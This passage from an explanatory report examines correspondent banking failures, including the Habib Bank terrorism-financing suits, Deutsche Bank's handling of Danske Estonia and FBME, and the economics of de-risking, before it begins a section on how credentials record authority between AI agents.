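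She had to distinguish an earlier case in which an appeals court rejected a claim against HSBC, which had also served Al Rajhi. HSBC had dropped Al Rajhi over terrorism concerns ten months before the attacks in that case. According to the plaintiffs, Habib received repeated warnings but kept Al Rajhi as one of its largest dollar-clearing customers. They also alleged that Habib exempted suspect customers from scrutiny, which is not a routine banking service. DFS had used the "good guy" list to show that Habib's controls were weak, and in the civil suits the list became evidence of what Habib knew.

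### The suits since *Twitter v. Taamneh*

In 2023 the Supreme Court made aiding-and-abetting claims harder to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, victims' relatives argued that Twitter and other companies had helped Islamic State by letting it use their platforms. The Court rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Second Circuit Gives Substantial Assistance to Banks* notes that "passive nonfeasance", or failing to act, is not enough. But the Court left open whether a company could be liable for providing routine services in an unusual way.

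Schofield thought this described the allegations against Habib. In December 2023, she refused to reconsider her ruling. In February 2025, she allowed the same claims by another 67 plaintiffs to proceed in *Hakimyar v. Habib Bank Limited* (Schofield, 2025).

Five months later, in *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Schofield's court, upheld the dismissal of aiding-and-abetting claims against Deutsche Bank, Standard Chartered and Danske Bank. Victims of attacks between 2011 and 2016 had brought the claims. JURIST's *US federal court upholds dismissal of terror victims’ claims against global banks* (2025) quotes the court as saying that the banks may have been indifferent or negligent, "but indifference is not enough".

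A correspondent that carelessly overlooks a nested bank can therefore face a large penalty from its regulator but owe the victims nothing, because it did not knowingly help whoever harmed them. Ignorance can be a defence in civil claims of this kind, provided the bank has not arranged to stay ignorant.

Other New York rulings have followed *Ashley*. Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit’s Decision* describes the March 2026 dismissal of claims against Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, as part of a trend. Fisch, Junck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* that the plaintiffs had not shown a definable link between Binance's conduct and the particular attacks. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

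The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, has been more receptive. In *Atchley v. AstraZeneca* (2026), it revived claims against medical companies that had supplied Iraq's health ministry. The plaintiffs allege that terrorist groups controlled the ministry. Under the court's approach, how strong the evidence of culpability must be depends on how closely the defendant's help was connected to the attack. Fisch and colleagues think the difference between the two courts may prove small, because the facts of the cases explain most of it.

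Information on the payment itself can change the result. In August 2026 a New York judge allowed some claims against Palestine Investment Bank over cheques marked "martyr" in Arabic, which were payments to the families of suicide bombers, according to Financial Services Perspectives. The judge dismissed the aiding-and-abetting and conspiracy claims but let the plaintiffs argue that the bank had itself committed an act of terrorism, the type of claim that had failed against Habib.

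The latest known ruling in the Habib suits, from February 2025, let the claims continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. It is unclear how the suits have fared since *Ashley*. In another case, a New York court has allowed Binance to renew its request for dismissal because of *Ashley*, and Habib has good reason to try the same. The plaintiffs can answer that keeping accounts for sanctioned people and exempting them from checks goes well beyond indifference. Their case is weaker on the link to the attacks, because when Schofield last ruled they had still not identified a specific terrorist payment through the New York branch.

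## Deutsche Bank, Danske Estonia and FBME

Deutsche Bank cleared dollars for years for two of its riskiest respondents, Danske Estonia and FBME. Danske Estonia was the Estonian branch of Denmark's largest bank, and FBME was a small bank registered in Tanzania and based in Cyprus. Deutsche Bank did this despite knowing a great deal about both, whereas Habib Bank's New York branch did not know about the nested banks whose dollars it was clearing.

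In July 2020 Deutsche agreed to pay DFS, the New York regulator, $150 million. The penalty also covered accounts Deutsche kept for Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, so only part of it concerns correspondent banking. Epstein attracted most of the attention, but MLex's *Deutsche Bank's Epstein, Danske settlement flashy for regulator, relatively cheap for bank* treats Deutsche's dealings with Danske Estonia and FBME as arguably the more relevant compliance failure.

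The table lists the totals from DFS's consent order. Most of them also appear in a law firm's summary, Willkie's *Deutsche Bank settles AML failings with New York state regulators* (2020).

| | Danske Estonia | FBME |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions cleared | 1,638,844 | 478,379 |
| Value | Over $267 billion | Over $618 billion |
| Flagged as suspicious | 340 | 826 |
| Flagged share | About 1 in 4,800 | About 1 in 580 |
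| Relationship ended | October 2015 | July 2014 |

The low share of flagged transactions is not reassuring, because few alerts can result from weak monitoring as well as from honest customers. Danske later concluded that its Estonian branch had sent billions of dollars linked to money laundering and other crimes through American banks.

### A risk score that reached its maximum in 2010

Danske acquired the Estonian business in 2007, along with many customers who lived or were registered outside Estonia. According to BloombergQuint's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup*, almost 60% of the payments that the branch cleared through Deutsche came from Russia and other former Soviet states.

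Deutsche rated its respondents' risk on a scale up to 10, and gave Danske Estonia an 8 in 2007, a 9 in 2009 and a 10 in September 2010. By early 2009 it had met Danske's representatives in New York, who assured it that the branch was moving away from non-resident customers, but the number of non-resident accounts then rose. In 2010 law enforcement began investigating some of the branch's suspicious transactions.

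Deutsche's compliance staff visited the branch to train its employees, and in April 2011 the director of AML compliance again raised the subject of the non-resident companies with Danske Estonia. After another visit in November 2013, the director concluded in a draft memorandum that there was a basis for closing the account. As far as DFS could tell, nobody else at Deutsche received the draft before the relationship ended. In September 2014 a senior compliance director recommended closing the account if the situation got worse. Deutsche ended the relationship in October 2015, five years after giving the branch its worst possible score.

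The 2014 recommendation was hard to act on. Danske Estonia's score was already 10, so it could not reflect any further deterioration, and Deutsche had no other agreed measure of "worse". The score may have prompted extra checks and meetings, but it did not force anyone to decide whether to keep the account.

Matthew Levine, who used to run enforcement at DFS, credits Deutsche with classifying both banks as high-risk. In *Deutsche Bank Sanctioned in Connection with Jeffrey Epstein Banking Relationship*, he blames senior managers for declining the advice of experienced compliance staff. That criticism fits the 2014 recommendation better than the 2013 memorandum, which managers apparently never saw. Leaving a finding in draft is in some ways worse than overruling it, because nobody has to give a reason for ignoring it.

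Deutsche was much more direct as it was ending the relationship. At a meeting in 2015, its representative told Danske that it would be comfortable serving only one of ten non-resident customers, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ERR News, the Estonian public broadcaster. A senior Deutsche employee also warned Danske about customers with links to Moldova. The Irish Times' *Deutsche Bank warned about Danske clients* reports that Danish regulators later found no material showing that Danske had investigated those customers in response.

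### FBME declines to name an owner

FBME had banked with Bankers Trust since the 1980s and became Deutsche's customer when Deutsche bought Bankers Trust. By 2005 Deutsche considered FBME high-risk, and it eventually raised FBME's risk score from 8 to 10. Deutsche knew that FBME employed only two compliance officers. In some years, Deutsche's software flagged suspicious FBME transactions more than twice a week, according to *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase* (Berthelsen, 2020).

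Deutsche Bank admonished FBME several times and demanded more information about its clients. FBME routinely failed to disclose who ultimately owned the companies behind its payments, and it once refused on secrecy grounds to name a client's owner, but Deutsche Bank continued to clear FBME's dollar payments.

A request for information works only if the correspondent bank acts when it gets no answer. Suppose the software flags a payment from an offshore company and Deutsche asks FBME who owns the company. If FBME names the owner, it may lose a client who values secrecy. If it declines and Deutsche does nothing, FBME keeps both the client and its own dollar account at Deutsche, so it has little reason to answer. Each refusal that Deutsche accepted also showed FBME that it could safely refuse again.

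A sanctions list is of little use to a correspondent that sees only the name of a front company. DFS found that one of the companies belonged to a Russian businessman affiliated with a Syrian facility that developed non-conventional weapons. FinCEN similarly alleged (as reproduced in Ernst & Young's *Transaction Review and Assessment*, 2014) that at least one FBME customer was a front for a Syrian research centre under US sanctions and used its account to move money through the American financial system.

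Deutsche met the same obstacle elsewhere. In 2011 its American arm flagged dozens of transactions by the Guarantee Agency, a Caribbean company with an account at Hungary's MKB Bank. Deutsche wanted to know who was behind the company, but MKB refused to disclose information, according to Direkt36's *Offshore company involved in suspicious transactions was protected by Hungarian bank*. Deutsche filed several reports with the US Treasury but still didn't know whose money it had moved.

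Secrecy or privacy law may require a respondent to refuse, so a correspondent can't fairly treat every refusal as a sign of crime. It can still decline to process payments for a client whose owner it can't identify. The manufacturer in the freight example would face the same choice if the sourcing company's agent wouldn't name its subcontractor. Although the sourcing company may have a good commercial reason not to name it, the manufacturer may have an equally good reason to withhold the booking authority.

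### The government makes the decision

Deutsche ended its relationship with FBME in July 2014, after FinCEN named FBME a "primary money laundering concern" under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. A finding under section 311 allows FinCEN to impose special measures on a foreign bank. It chose the fifth, which prohibits American financial institutions from opening or maintaining correspondent or payable-through accounts for FBME. FBME disputed the allegations, which included working with organised crime and terrorist groups.

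In July 2014 FinCEN had only proposed the ban. It completed the rule a year later, but a federal court blocked it before it took effect, and FinCEN issued a replacement in March 2016 (FinCEN, 2016). The court sent the replacement back that September because FinCEN had not meaningfully answered FBME's objections to its use of aggregate data from suspicious activity reports. FinCEN had to answer them in a *Supplement to the Final Rule Imposing the Fifth Special Measure*. The court lifted its block in April 2017, according to FinCEN's *Update Regarding Imposition of Fifth Special Measure against FBME Bank, Ltd*, and FBME appealed.

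FBME therefore lost its account at Deutsche almost three years before the ban took legal effect, which shows how powerful a section 311 finding is. A wrongly named bank can lose its correspondents long before a judge hears its side, so the court was reasonable to insist on a proper answer.

A correspondent needs its own exit rule rather than waiting for such a finding, because FinCEN acts against few banks, and by the time it does, the correspondent may have cleared billions. DFS later penalised Nordea, a Nordic bank, for waiting too long, among other failures, and Nordea agreed to pay $35 million. The law firm Winston & Strawn reports that Nordea had often identified risks at Latvia's ABLV Bank but ended the relationship only in 2018, when it learned of FinCEN's concerns. DFS said the exit "came too late". FinCEN still uses section 311, more recently against MBaer Merchant Bank, according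 to the lawyer Emily C. Friedman.

### Three gaps in the written policies

DFS traced part of the failure to Deutsche's written policies, which lacked specific criteria for when to end a correspondent relationship or take lesser steps to reduce the risk. Employees could raise a score, hold a meeting or write a memorandum, but no combination of events required the bank to restrict or close an account. The bank faced the same decision every year, and the easiest choice was to continue the relationship.

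Written criteria could have covered the events that kept recurring. For example, a bank might suspend payments for any client whose owner the respondent refuses to name, and require a manager outside the business line to sign if an account stays open for more than a year at the maximum score. This wouldn't guarantee a good decision, but a named person would have to decide. However, rigid rules can force a bank to abandon a respondent that is improving.

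American banks also collect a shell-bank certificate from foreign respondents, but Deutsche's policies did not clearly provide for closing an account if the respondent failed to supply an appropriate one. Its requests to FBME had the same weakness, because Deutsche's rules did not settle what would happen if a requested document never came.

Deutsche also lacked a practical procedure for finding out whether other banks were using a respondent's account. Willkie describes this finding more generally, as a failure to give staff enough guidance to carry out the AML policies. Employees who know that nesting matters still need to know which payments to examine, what to ask the respondent and what to do if the reply is evasive. Deutsche was therefore exposed to hidden nesting, as Habib was, in addition to the risks it could already see.

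### Why Deutsche stayed

According to the consent order, Deutsche worried that dropping the Estonian branch might jeopardise its wider business with Danske. The branch was a small part of a valuable customer. Compliance staff were comparing the branch's risk with its value, while a manager responsible for Danske could lose the whole group's business.

JPMorgan was also a correspondent for Danske Estonia and FBME, and it left both before Deutsche did. It left FBME in 2009, five years before Deutsche, after growing frustrated with the bank's failure to explain certain transactions. It also disliked FBME's "hold mail" service, which let clients use the bank's address and so limited their paper trail. Deutsche had received unsatisfactory answers from FBME too, so a lack of warning doesn't explain its decision to stay.

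JPMorgan deserves less credit in the comparison over Danske Estonia, which it kept as a client until 2013. Early that year, its main federal regulator had faulted its due diligence and ordered it to fix its AML controls. Berthelsen describes how JPMorgan then reviewed hundreds of clients and dropped many of them. Its better timing may be due as much to its regulator as to its judgement of the branch.

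Penalties did little to change the calculation while the relationships lasted, because they came years later. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve also fined Deutsche $186.4 million, of which $140.2 million was for violating earlier orders on sanctions and money laundering. The other $46.2 million concerned Danske Estonia. According to the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist*, Deutsche had not done enough to reduce the risk, despite consistently high risk ratings, many suspicious activity reports and serious concerns from senior compliance staff in 2013 and 2014. The Danske Estonia portion was less than two cents for every $100 cleared. The Federal Reserve did not publish what Deutsche had earned from the account, so it is unclear whether the business was still profitable after the penalty.

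Deutsche has a reasonable defence on some points. It believed it could manage the risk through closer monitoring, and keeping a risky respondent is not in itself a violation. FATF's guidance, published after both relationships had ended, also favours trying restrictions before ending a relationship. Deutsche acknowledged deficiencies in its oversight but found no intentional effort to facilitate unlawful activity. The Federal Reserve accepted that Deutsche ended its relationship with Danske Estonia on its own initiative, and Deutsche settled that case without admitting or denying the allegations.

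DFS gave substantial weight to Deutsche's "exemplary cooperation" and to repairs that began before the investigation. Deutsche had spent almost $1 billion on training and controls and employed more than 1,500 people in this work, according to Fortune (2020). This spending didn't address the main criticism, because Deutsche's staff had identified the risk correctly with the resources they had, and more staff would have produced more warnings. Three years later, the Federal Reserve found that the bank had made insufficient progress on its repairs.

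### What Danske told its correspondents

Deutsche was also dealing with a respondent that lied to its correspondents. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and admitted misleading three American banks about its Estonian branch's customers and controls. The branch moved about $160 billion through these banks for non-resident customers between 2007 and 2016.

Prosecutors did not name the three banks. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as accurate, "U.S. Bank 1" is probably JPMorgan, because it ended its relationship with the branch in 2013, as JPMorgan did. "U.S. Bank 2" is probably Deutsche, because it stopped processing the branch's payments in 2015, as Deutsche did.

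When Bank 1 visited the branch in September 2008, employees truthfully told it that if it queried a client, they would advise the client to split its business among two or three companies to avoid attention. Bank 1 objected. In a call that November, Danske's executives blamed a misunderstanding and said that the branch did no such thing. They also promised automated monitoring, but the branch never received it because Danske had decided that moving the branch to the group's computer system would be too expensive. Bank 1 kept the account for another five years.

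A later exchange shows how a respondent can answer a request and still defeat its purpose. In December 2011, Bank 1 asked the branch about a shell company that appeared to deal with sanctioned entities. The branch named the owner but denied having more information about the company or its affiliates, although the owner had three other accounts there. Two months later, Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending the company's payments. The branch replied, truthfully, that the company no longer had an account, but the owner kept using the other three. When a Bank 1 employee discovered the practice, she changed the procedure so that respondents had to confirm in writing that they had dropped the owner as well as the company.

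In 2013 Danske needed a replacement for Bank 1 and approached "U.S. Bank 3". Danske said it wanted to use fewer payment providers and did not mention Bank 1's concerns. On the application forms, the branch's head of AML wrote that the branch had no high-risk customers and falsely answered "yes" to three questions about its controls. In a discussion of how to hide the business from Danske's head office, an executive at the branch wrote that appearances mattered more than the facts.

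Bank 3 opened the account. In July 2014 it met a Danske compliance executive, found his answers reassuring and cancelled a planned visit to Estonia. By then Danske had a whistleblower's complaint and two sets of audit findings that contradicted those answers. In May 2015 Bank 3 asked Danske not to send it any payments for shell companies. Danske did nothing for three months. After Bank 2 left, Danske rerouted Bank 2's share of the traffic to Bank 3. More than $200 million in non-resident payments followed, including some for suspicious shell companies.

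Each bank that left protected itself, but the payments moved to another bank. Bank 3 could have made a better decision if it had known why Bank 1 was leaving, but it relied on Danske for the explanation. Bank 1 had let the branch close its account voluntarily to preserve its relationship with the rest of Danske, which made its exit less informative to other banks. The same incentive kept Deutsche in the relationship.

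Danske's lies excuse Deutsche only in part. They help explain why a correspondent might have believed the branch was improving in 2009, but not why Deutsche kept the account open after its own staff had seen non-resident business grow, rated the branch a 10 and found a basis for closing the account.

Danske agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. According to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, about $850 million in payments to American securities regulators and Danish authorities would count towards that sum. Danske Bank (2022) put the combined settlement at 15.3 billion Danish kroner, accepted the findings and apologised "unreservedly". According to the bank, its three years of corporate probation ended in December 2025, which closed the authorities' last formal proceeding over the non-resident business.

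The conviction rests on false answers to due-diligence questions, not on money laundering. Dawson and Leotta (2023), in *United States v. Danske Bank*, call this a new and far-reaching theory of liability because it can apply to a foreign bank that has no American branch, even if the deceived bank lost no money. They expect it to improve controls at banks around the world. It does make lying on a questionnaire riskier. But the theory depends on a false statement, and a respondent that openly refuses to name an owner, as FBME did, has not made one. Unless the correspondent restricts or closes the account, the respondent may find it safer to withhold the name than to disclose it or lie.

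## Why banks cut off whole groups of customers

Deutsche Bank kept Danske Estonia and FBME as customers long after its own staff had seen the danger. During the same years, many large banks were closing correspondent accounts, including accounts for banks in small countries that depend on them. De-risking means ending relationships with whole countries or classes of customer instead of managing the risk of each. A correspondent that does this avoids the kind of judgement Deutsche got wrong, but honest respondents lose their accounts along with dishonest ones.

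### Fewer relationships, more payments

The best measure of the withdrawal is CPMI's count of "active correspondents", which uses data from Swift, the network that carries most cross-border payment messages. The count includes each bank that sent or received payments between a given pair of countries, so a bank that deals with five countries can be counted five times.

On this measure, the number of correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, according to *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*. CPMI's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed* (2021) puts the fall at about 25% by 2020, and the latest figures show a fall of about 30% by 2022. Between 2011 and 2022, the number of payments grew by 61% and their value by 37%, according to *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023), an article from Australia's central bank. The average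 remaining relationship therefore carried about 2.3 times as many payments in 2022 as in 2011.

Part of that growth may come from longer payment chains, because a payment that crosses two borders instead of one can produce an extra message. CPMI promised annual figures only until 2023, and the series ends with 2022 data, so it is unclear how far banks have continued to withdraw since then.

Pacific islands lost the largest share of their correspondents, as the figures from CPMI (2023) show.

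| Sub-region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Change for US dollar payments |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | −62.6% | −76.0% |
| Polynesia | −54.0% | −65.5% |
| Caribbean | −52.1% | −50.7% |
| South America | −50.5% | −53.8% |
| Western Europe | −31.4% | −37.6% |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% |

The share of correspondent relationships a country loses is a poor measure of hardship. Of the seven Pacific countries covered in *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific*, Timor-Leste lost the most relationships (78%) but did not appear to be under any pressure. Tonga lost the fewest (49%), yet two of its small banks had recently lost their US dollar accounts. A country can lose most of its correspondents without much harm if the remaining ones serve every local bank.

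### The sum behind an exit

A correspondent has a reason to keep a respondent only if the yearly margin on the account exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that an account brings in a margin of $200,000 a year and costs $120,000 a year to check. If the correspondent thinks there is a 0.1% chance each year that the account will lead to a $150 million penalty, the expected penalty is $150,000 a year. The total cost is then $270,000, so the bank closes the account. If it thinks the chance is 0.02%, the expected penalty is $30,000 and the total cost is $150,000, so it keeps the account.

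The bank is indifferent between keeping and dropping the respondent when the chance is one in 1,875. A compliance officer can tell a well-run respondent from a badly run one, but I doubt that anyone can distinguish a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-5,000 chance by reviewing a file. The bank therefore has to guess, and news of a large fine at another bank may be enough to change its decision.

The same sum shows why small, honest respondents tend to go first.

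| Invented respondent | Margin | Checking cost | Chance of a $150 million penalty | Average yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and perfectly honest | $100,000 | $120,000 | 0% | −$20,000: leave |
| Medium, low risk | $200,000 | $120,000 | 0.02% | +$50,000: stay |
| Medium, higher risk | $200,000 | $120,000 | 0.1% | −$70,000: leave |
| Large and dangerous | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | 1% | +$200,000: stay |

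The small bank loses its account even though it poses no risk, because much of the checking cost is the same whatever the account's size, while the large bank keeps its account despite a one-in-100 chance of disaster every year. Deutsche's reluctance to drop Danske Estonia, and perhaps lose the rest of the Danske group with it, fits this pattern. A company deciding which outside AI agents to accept could exclude small operators for the same reason.

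Respondent banks also find it hard to prove that they are honest. A correspondent that judges them by their country's reputation may treat a bank with a true risk of 0.02% as if its risk were 0.1%.

A correspondent can instead pay for more checks. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) model this choice in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*. Each extra check costs money but reduces the expected penalty, and the bank chooses the amount of checking that minimizes the total cost. If regulators label a country risky, the expected penalty rises at every level of checking, so the bank checks more and its minimum total cost rises too. In the invented example, another $40,000 of checks might reduce the chance of a penalty from 0.1% to 0.02%. The total would then be $190,000, which is $10,000 below the respondent's margin, so the bank would keep the account. A respondent with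 a margin of $180,000 would still lose its account.

Real checking costs can be lower than these but still large for a small account. Collin and colleagues cite a British bank's estimate that enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of maintaining a correspondent relationship, which would otherwise be no more than £2,400. They also cite research in which a firm's lost business after a regulatory fine cost it more than seven times as much as the fine. A bank that counts this lost business will end a relationship at a much lower chance of a penalty.

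### Which countries lost correspondents

*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* compares each country's loss of correspondents between 2012 and 2018 with its economy, its perceived corruption and its record on money laundering. Countries that FATF repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents. Countries perceived as more corrupt also lost more, while economic growth and growing trade helped countries keep them. Offshore financial centres lost 11 percentage points more, but this difference disappeared after accounting for corruption and weak controls against money laundering, partly because several prominent centres dropped out of the sample.

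Two results are harder to explain by risk and profit. Countries that had spent more years under US sanctions did not tend to lose more correspondents, and some long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained them. Market size also made little difference to the rate at which a country lost correspondents.

The second result is consistent with the exit arithmetic, which concerns the size of a respondent, not of its country. Industry reports suggest that local banks in the South Pacific lost more correspondent relationships than regional and international banks did. A foreign-owned bank there can offer a correspondent other business, or reach the major currencies through its parent. The pattern of losses supports the claim that correspondents drop small respondents first, although industry reports are weaker evidence than account-level data.

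The comparison between countries is also a correlation, from a simple regression that the researchers call preliminary. It suggests that banks did not withdraw at random, but it doesn't show that they dropped the riskiest respondents within each country.

### Exporters that lost their banks' connections

In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when local banks lost correspondents. They surveyed banks about these losses and located the banks' branches. They then paired each exporter in a town where a bank had lost a correspondent with a similar exporter, from the same industry and country, in a town where no bank had yet lost one. The matched sample contained 23,751 firms.

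In the year of the loss, firms in the affected towns became 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than their counterparts. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Export revenue was 53% lower after two years. Domestic sales replaced only part of the lost revenue, and the firms' workforces were 11.8% smaller after four years.

A later version of the study links each firm to its main bank instead of to every bank in town. Borchert and De Haas summarise it in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). In this version, affected firms are 19.8 percentage points less likely to export after four years, and their export revenue is 57% lower. Small and young firms suffered most, as did firms whose bank had few correspondents to begin with. Across 17 countries in emerging Europe, exports grew 8 percentage points more slowly where many correspondents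 had left than where few or none had.

These estimates are causal only if the two groups of firms would have followed the same trend without the losses. With their main method, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups before the losses, but with a second method they found small differences. Both methods show substantial harm, but their four-year figures differ too much for the exact size to be reliable.

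The correspondent bank compares its own margin with its own costs. It doesn't count any of this harm, such as a furniture maker in Croatia no longer being able to get paid from abroad.

### Where the payments go

Closing an account does little to stop money laundering if the same payments continue through another bank. This happened with Danske Estonia, whose payments moved to a third American bank after two others stopped serving it.

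Most countries can still reach each other by some route. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* uses records of deposits between banks to examine nearly 46,000 pairs of sending and receiving countries. At least 14% had a direct connection in 2018. Another 74% could connect through one other country, and 6% through two. Banks in eight countries or territories could not receive payments in any of these ways. These are only possible routes, and a bank along one may refuse the business.

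Sanctions provide the clearest evidence that banks use longer routes. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* combines data on correspondent relationships with American, EU and British sanctions lists since 2021, and compares sanctioned banks with other banks in the same country. The sanctioned banks lost important correspondents, especially those that gave them the most direct access to currencies such as the dollar, but they often stayed connected through longer and more fragile chains.

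The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a dollar payment from Azerbaijan to an exporter in Belarus. JPMorgan takes the money from the Azerbaijani bank's account, Citi credits the Belarusian bank, and the two American banks settle through the Federal Reserve. If the United States sanctioned the Belarusian bank, Citi would probably drop it, and the Belarusian bank would need intermediaries outside the United States to receive dollars.

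The study shows that rerouting is possible, but not how often it follows an ordinary account closure, because a sanctioned bank has an unusually strong motive to find another route. If a bank does reroute its payments, they become harder to check. Suppose the New York correspondent drops a small bank, which then becomes a nested bank by opening an account with a larger respondent that the same correspondent serves. The small bank's payments still pass through New York, but the correspondent no longer has a file on the bank or a right to question it directly.

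Some payments seem to stop altogether or to leave the banking system. Collin and colleagues used monthly Swift data from 2004 to mid-2014 to study FATF's public lists of countries with weak anti-money-laundering controls. The number of payments that a country received fell by 7–10% after FATF listed it, with no consistent change in the number it sent. Rerouting alone can't easily explain the fall, because a payment that took a longer route would still be counted on arrival. The researchers found no sign that banks in strictly regulated countries cut back the most, although they had expected this.

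FATF's grey list names countries that are working with it to fix their weaknesses, and imposes no formal restrictions on payments. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found that banking and capital inflows still fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP after a listing, and that only 40–70% of the fall reversed once FATF removed the country. They think the recovery is incomplete because banks take longer to rebuild a correspondent relationship than to end one.

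There is much less evidence on cash and informal channels. *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* mentions anecdotal reports of money-transfer companies carrying cash into the region, and cites a news story headlined "What Happened When $2.7m Arrived in a Backpack". Money sent home by migrants rose between 2012 and 2018 in most countries that lost correspondents. Some of this money may have moved outside the banks, but the remaining correspondents could equally have handled it.

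### Why the banks left

Banks, regulators and researchers disagree about how much of the withdrawal to blame on penalties, unclear duties, low profits or weak controls in the respondent banks' countries. These explanations are largely compatible, because each can affect a bank's calculation of whether to leave. Low profits reduce the margin, penalties increase the possible loss, weak controls make a penalty more likely, and unclear duties can raise both the cost of checking and the bank's estimate of its risk.

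Surveys don't separate these reasons well either, since a bank that drops an account because the checks cost too much could truthfully cite strategy, profitability or compliance. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* describes a 2017 Financial Stability Board survey in which about 40% of banks cited a change in business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third cited poor profitability, including the cost of due diligence, and about 22% of correspondents cited compliance or reputation. Borchert and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019 and received full answers from 91 banks in 28 economies. Of these banks, 37% said the account did not bring in enough business to justify the extra checks, 32% blamed stricter AML enforcement, and only 3% cited lower demand from customers.

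The evidence that penalties led banks to cut off customers rests largely on timing. In June 2014 American authorities fined BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside $1.1 billion, and the fine was about 4.7 times the previous record, HSBC's $1.9 billion. Borchert and colleagues show that correspondent business then became steadily more concentrated in fewer banks, after little change in the two years before. If the invented $150 million penalty grows by the same factor, to about $700 million, even the respondent with a 0.02% chance of triggering it costs $260,000 a year and loses its account.

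Still, BNP's offence was violating sanctions, which is very different from overlooking a nested bank, so a correspondent with reasonable controls had less to fear than the headline suggested. The number of correspondents had also begun to fall before 2014.

The Federal Reserve paper *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) finds that money-laundering risk adds more to the cost of cross-border payments in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. This is further evidence that banks respond to enforcement as well as to the risk itself.

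Unclear duties seem to have been a less important cause. FATF and American regulators both issued reassurances about KYCC in the second half of 2016. If confusion had been driving the exits, they should then have slowed, but CPMI's figures show a faster decline in 2017 than in 2016 in every region except Africa. In Europe outside the east, for example, the yearly loss rose from 3.5% to 5.8%. The decline was slower in every region by 2022, so the guidance may have helped eventually, or banks may have had fewer marginal accounts left to close. I think cost and fear of penalties caused most of the exits, and weak local controls influenced where banks made cuts.

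### What might keep the accounts open

Governments could relax the rules, but they would lose some of the benefits. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) used the staggered timing of FATF's country evaluations to estimate the effects of stronger AML policies. Trade between countries fell by 4% on average, but foreign direct investment rose by 8% and the detection of money-laundering cases by 31%. The trade loss was much smaller where a country's policies became more like those of its trading partners. The researchers found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud.

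Cheaper checks are a more promising remedy. With a shared questionnaire, a respondent can give many correspondents the same answers. A shared register goes further by storing identity documents and other due-diligence information. If a register cut the checking cost in the invented example from $120,000 to $40,000, the correspondent could keep the medium-sized respondent even with a 0.1% chance of a penalty, since the total cost would be $190,000. The register would help the small, honest respondent most, turning a $20,000 loss into a $60,000 profit.

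Afreximbank, an African trade-finance bank, launched a register called Mansa in 2018, and JPMorgan described a network of more than 400 banks that exchange such information. South Pacific central banks began looking into a regional electronic system in 2020, but decided in June 2022 to put national systems first. National systems may be easier to set up, but they save less, because a correspondent must learn to trust several small registers instead of one. The correspondent is also exposed if a register's information is wrong, unless regulators agree that it may rely on the register.

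Governments can also support the accounts directly. Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, promised more investment in Pacific financial systems at a forum in Brisbane in July 2024, according to Deccan Herald's *Australia pledges more funds for Pacific banking amid China interest*. Strategic rivalry is part of the reason. Collins, then at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that four of every five banks leaving the Pacific were Western and that China was the exception to the retreat. The Reserve Bank of Australia has called for public and private institutions to work together to keep correspondents from withdrawing completely from any country.

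In the example with a 0.1% chance of a penalty, a subsidy of more than $70,000 a year would keep the account open. But the subsidy doesn't reduce the risk, so the correspondent may close the account when the money stops. Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, also trains its Pacific counterparts and helps them install software for analysing suspicious payments. If that makes the respondents safer, correspondents have a reason to keep the accounts open after the support ends.

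An August 2025 US executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, calls for banks to base decisions on individual, objective assessments of risk and directs regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance. This is close to a rule against de-risking, but its purpose is to protect Americans from losing accounts over their politics, religion or lawful business, so it offers little to a foreign respondent such as a savings bank in Tonga. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on enforcement could help foreign respondents more, because it would make a penalty less likely for a correspondent with a sound programme.

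American officials have meanwhile continued to cut off individual foreign institutions. In June 2025 FinCEN issued orders prohibiting transfers between American financial institutions and three Mexican firms, CIBanco, Intercam and Vector, which it accused of laundering money for drug cartels. Its more recent action against the Swiss bank MBaer named only that bank. Orders like these identify which institutions correspondents should drop, and do not require them to abandon every other bank in Mexico or Switzerland.

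## What digital credentials record when one agent authorises another

A bank that clears a payment usually gets a message with the payer's name in it, though the name may be false. An AI agent that gets an order from another agent relies on a credential, a piece of data that its software can check before acting. In the freight example, the shipping line's agent D would use a credential to decide whether the manufacturer had authorised the booking, and up to what price. Current credentials show fairly reliably which agent made the latest request, but much less reliably whom that agent was acting for, especially if the agents belong to different companies.

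### Access tokens and token exchange

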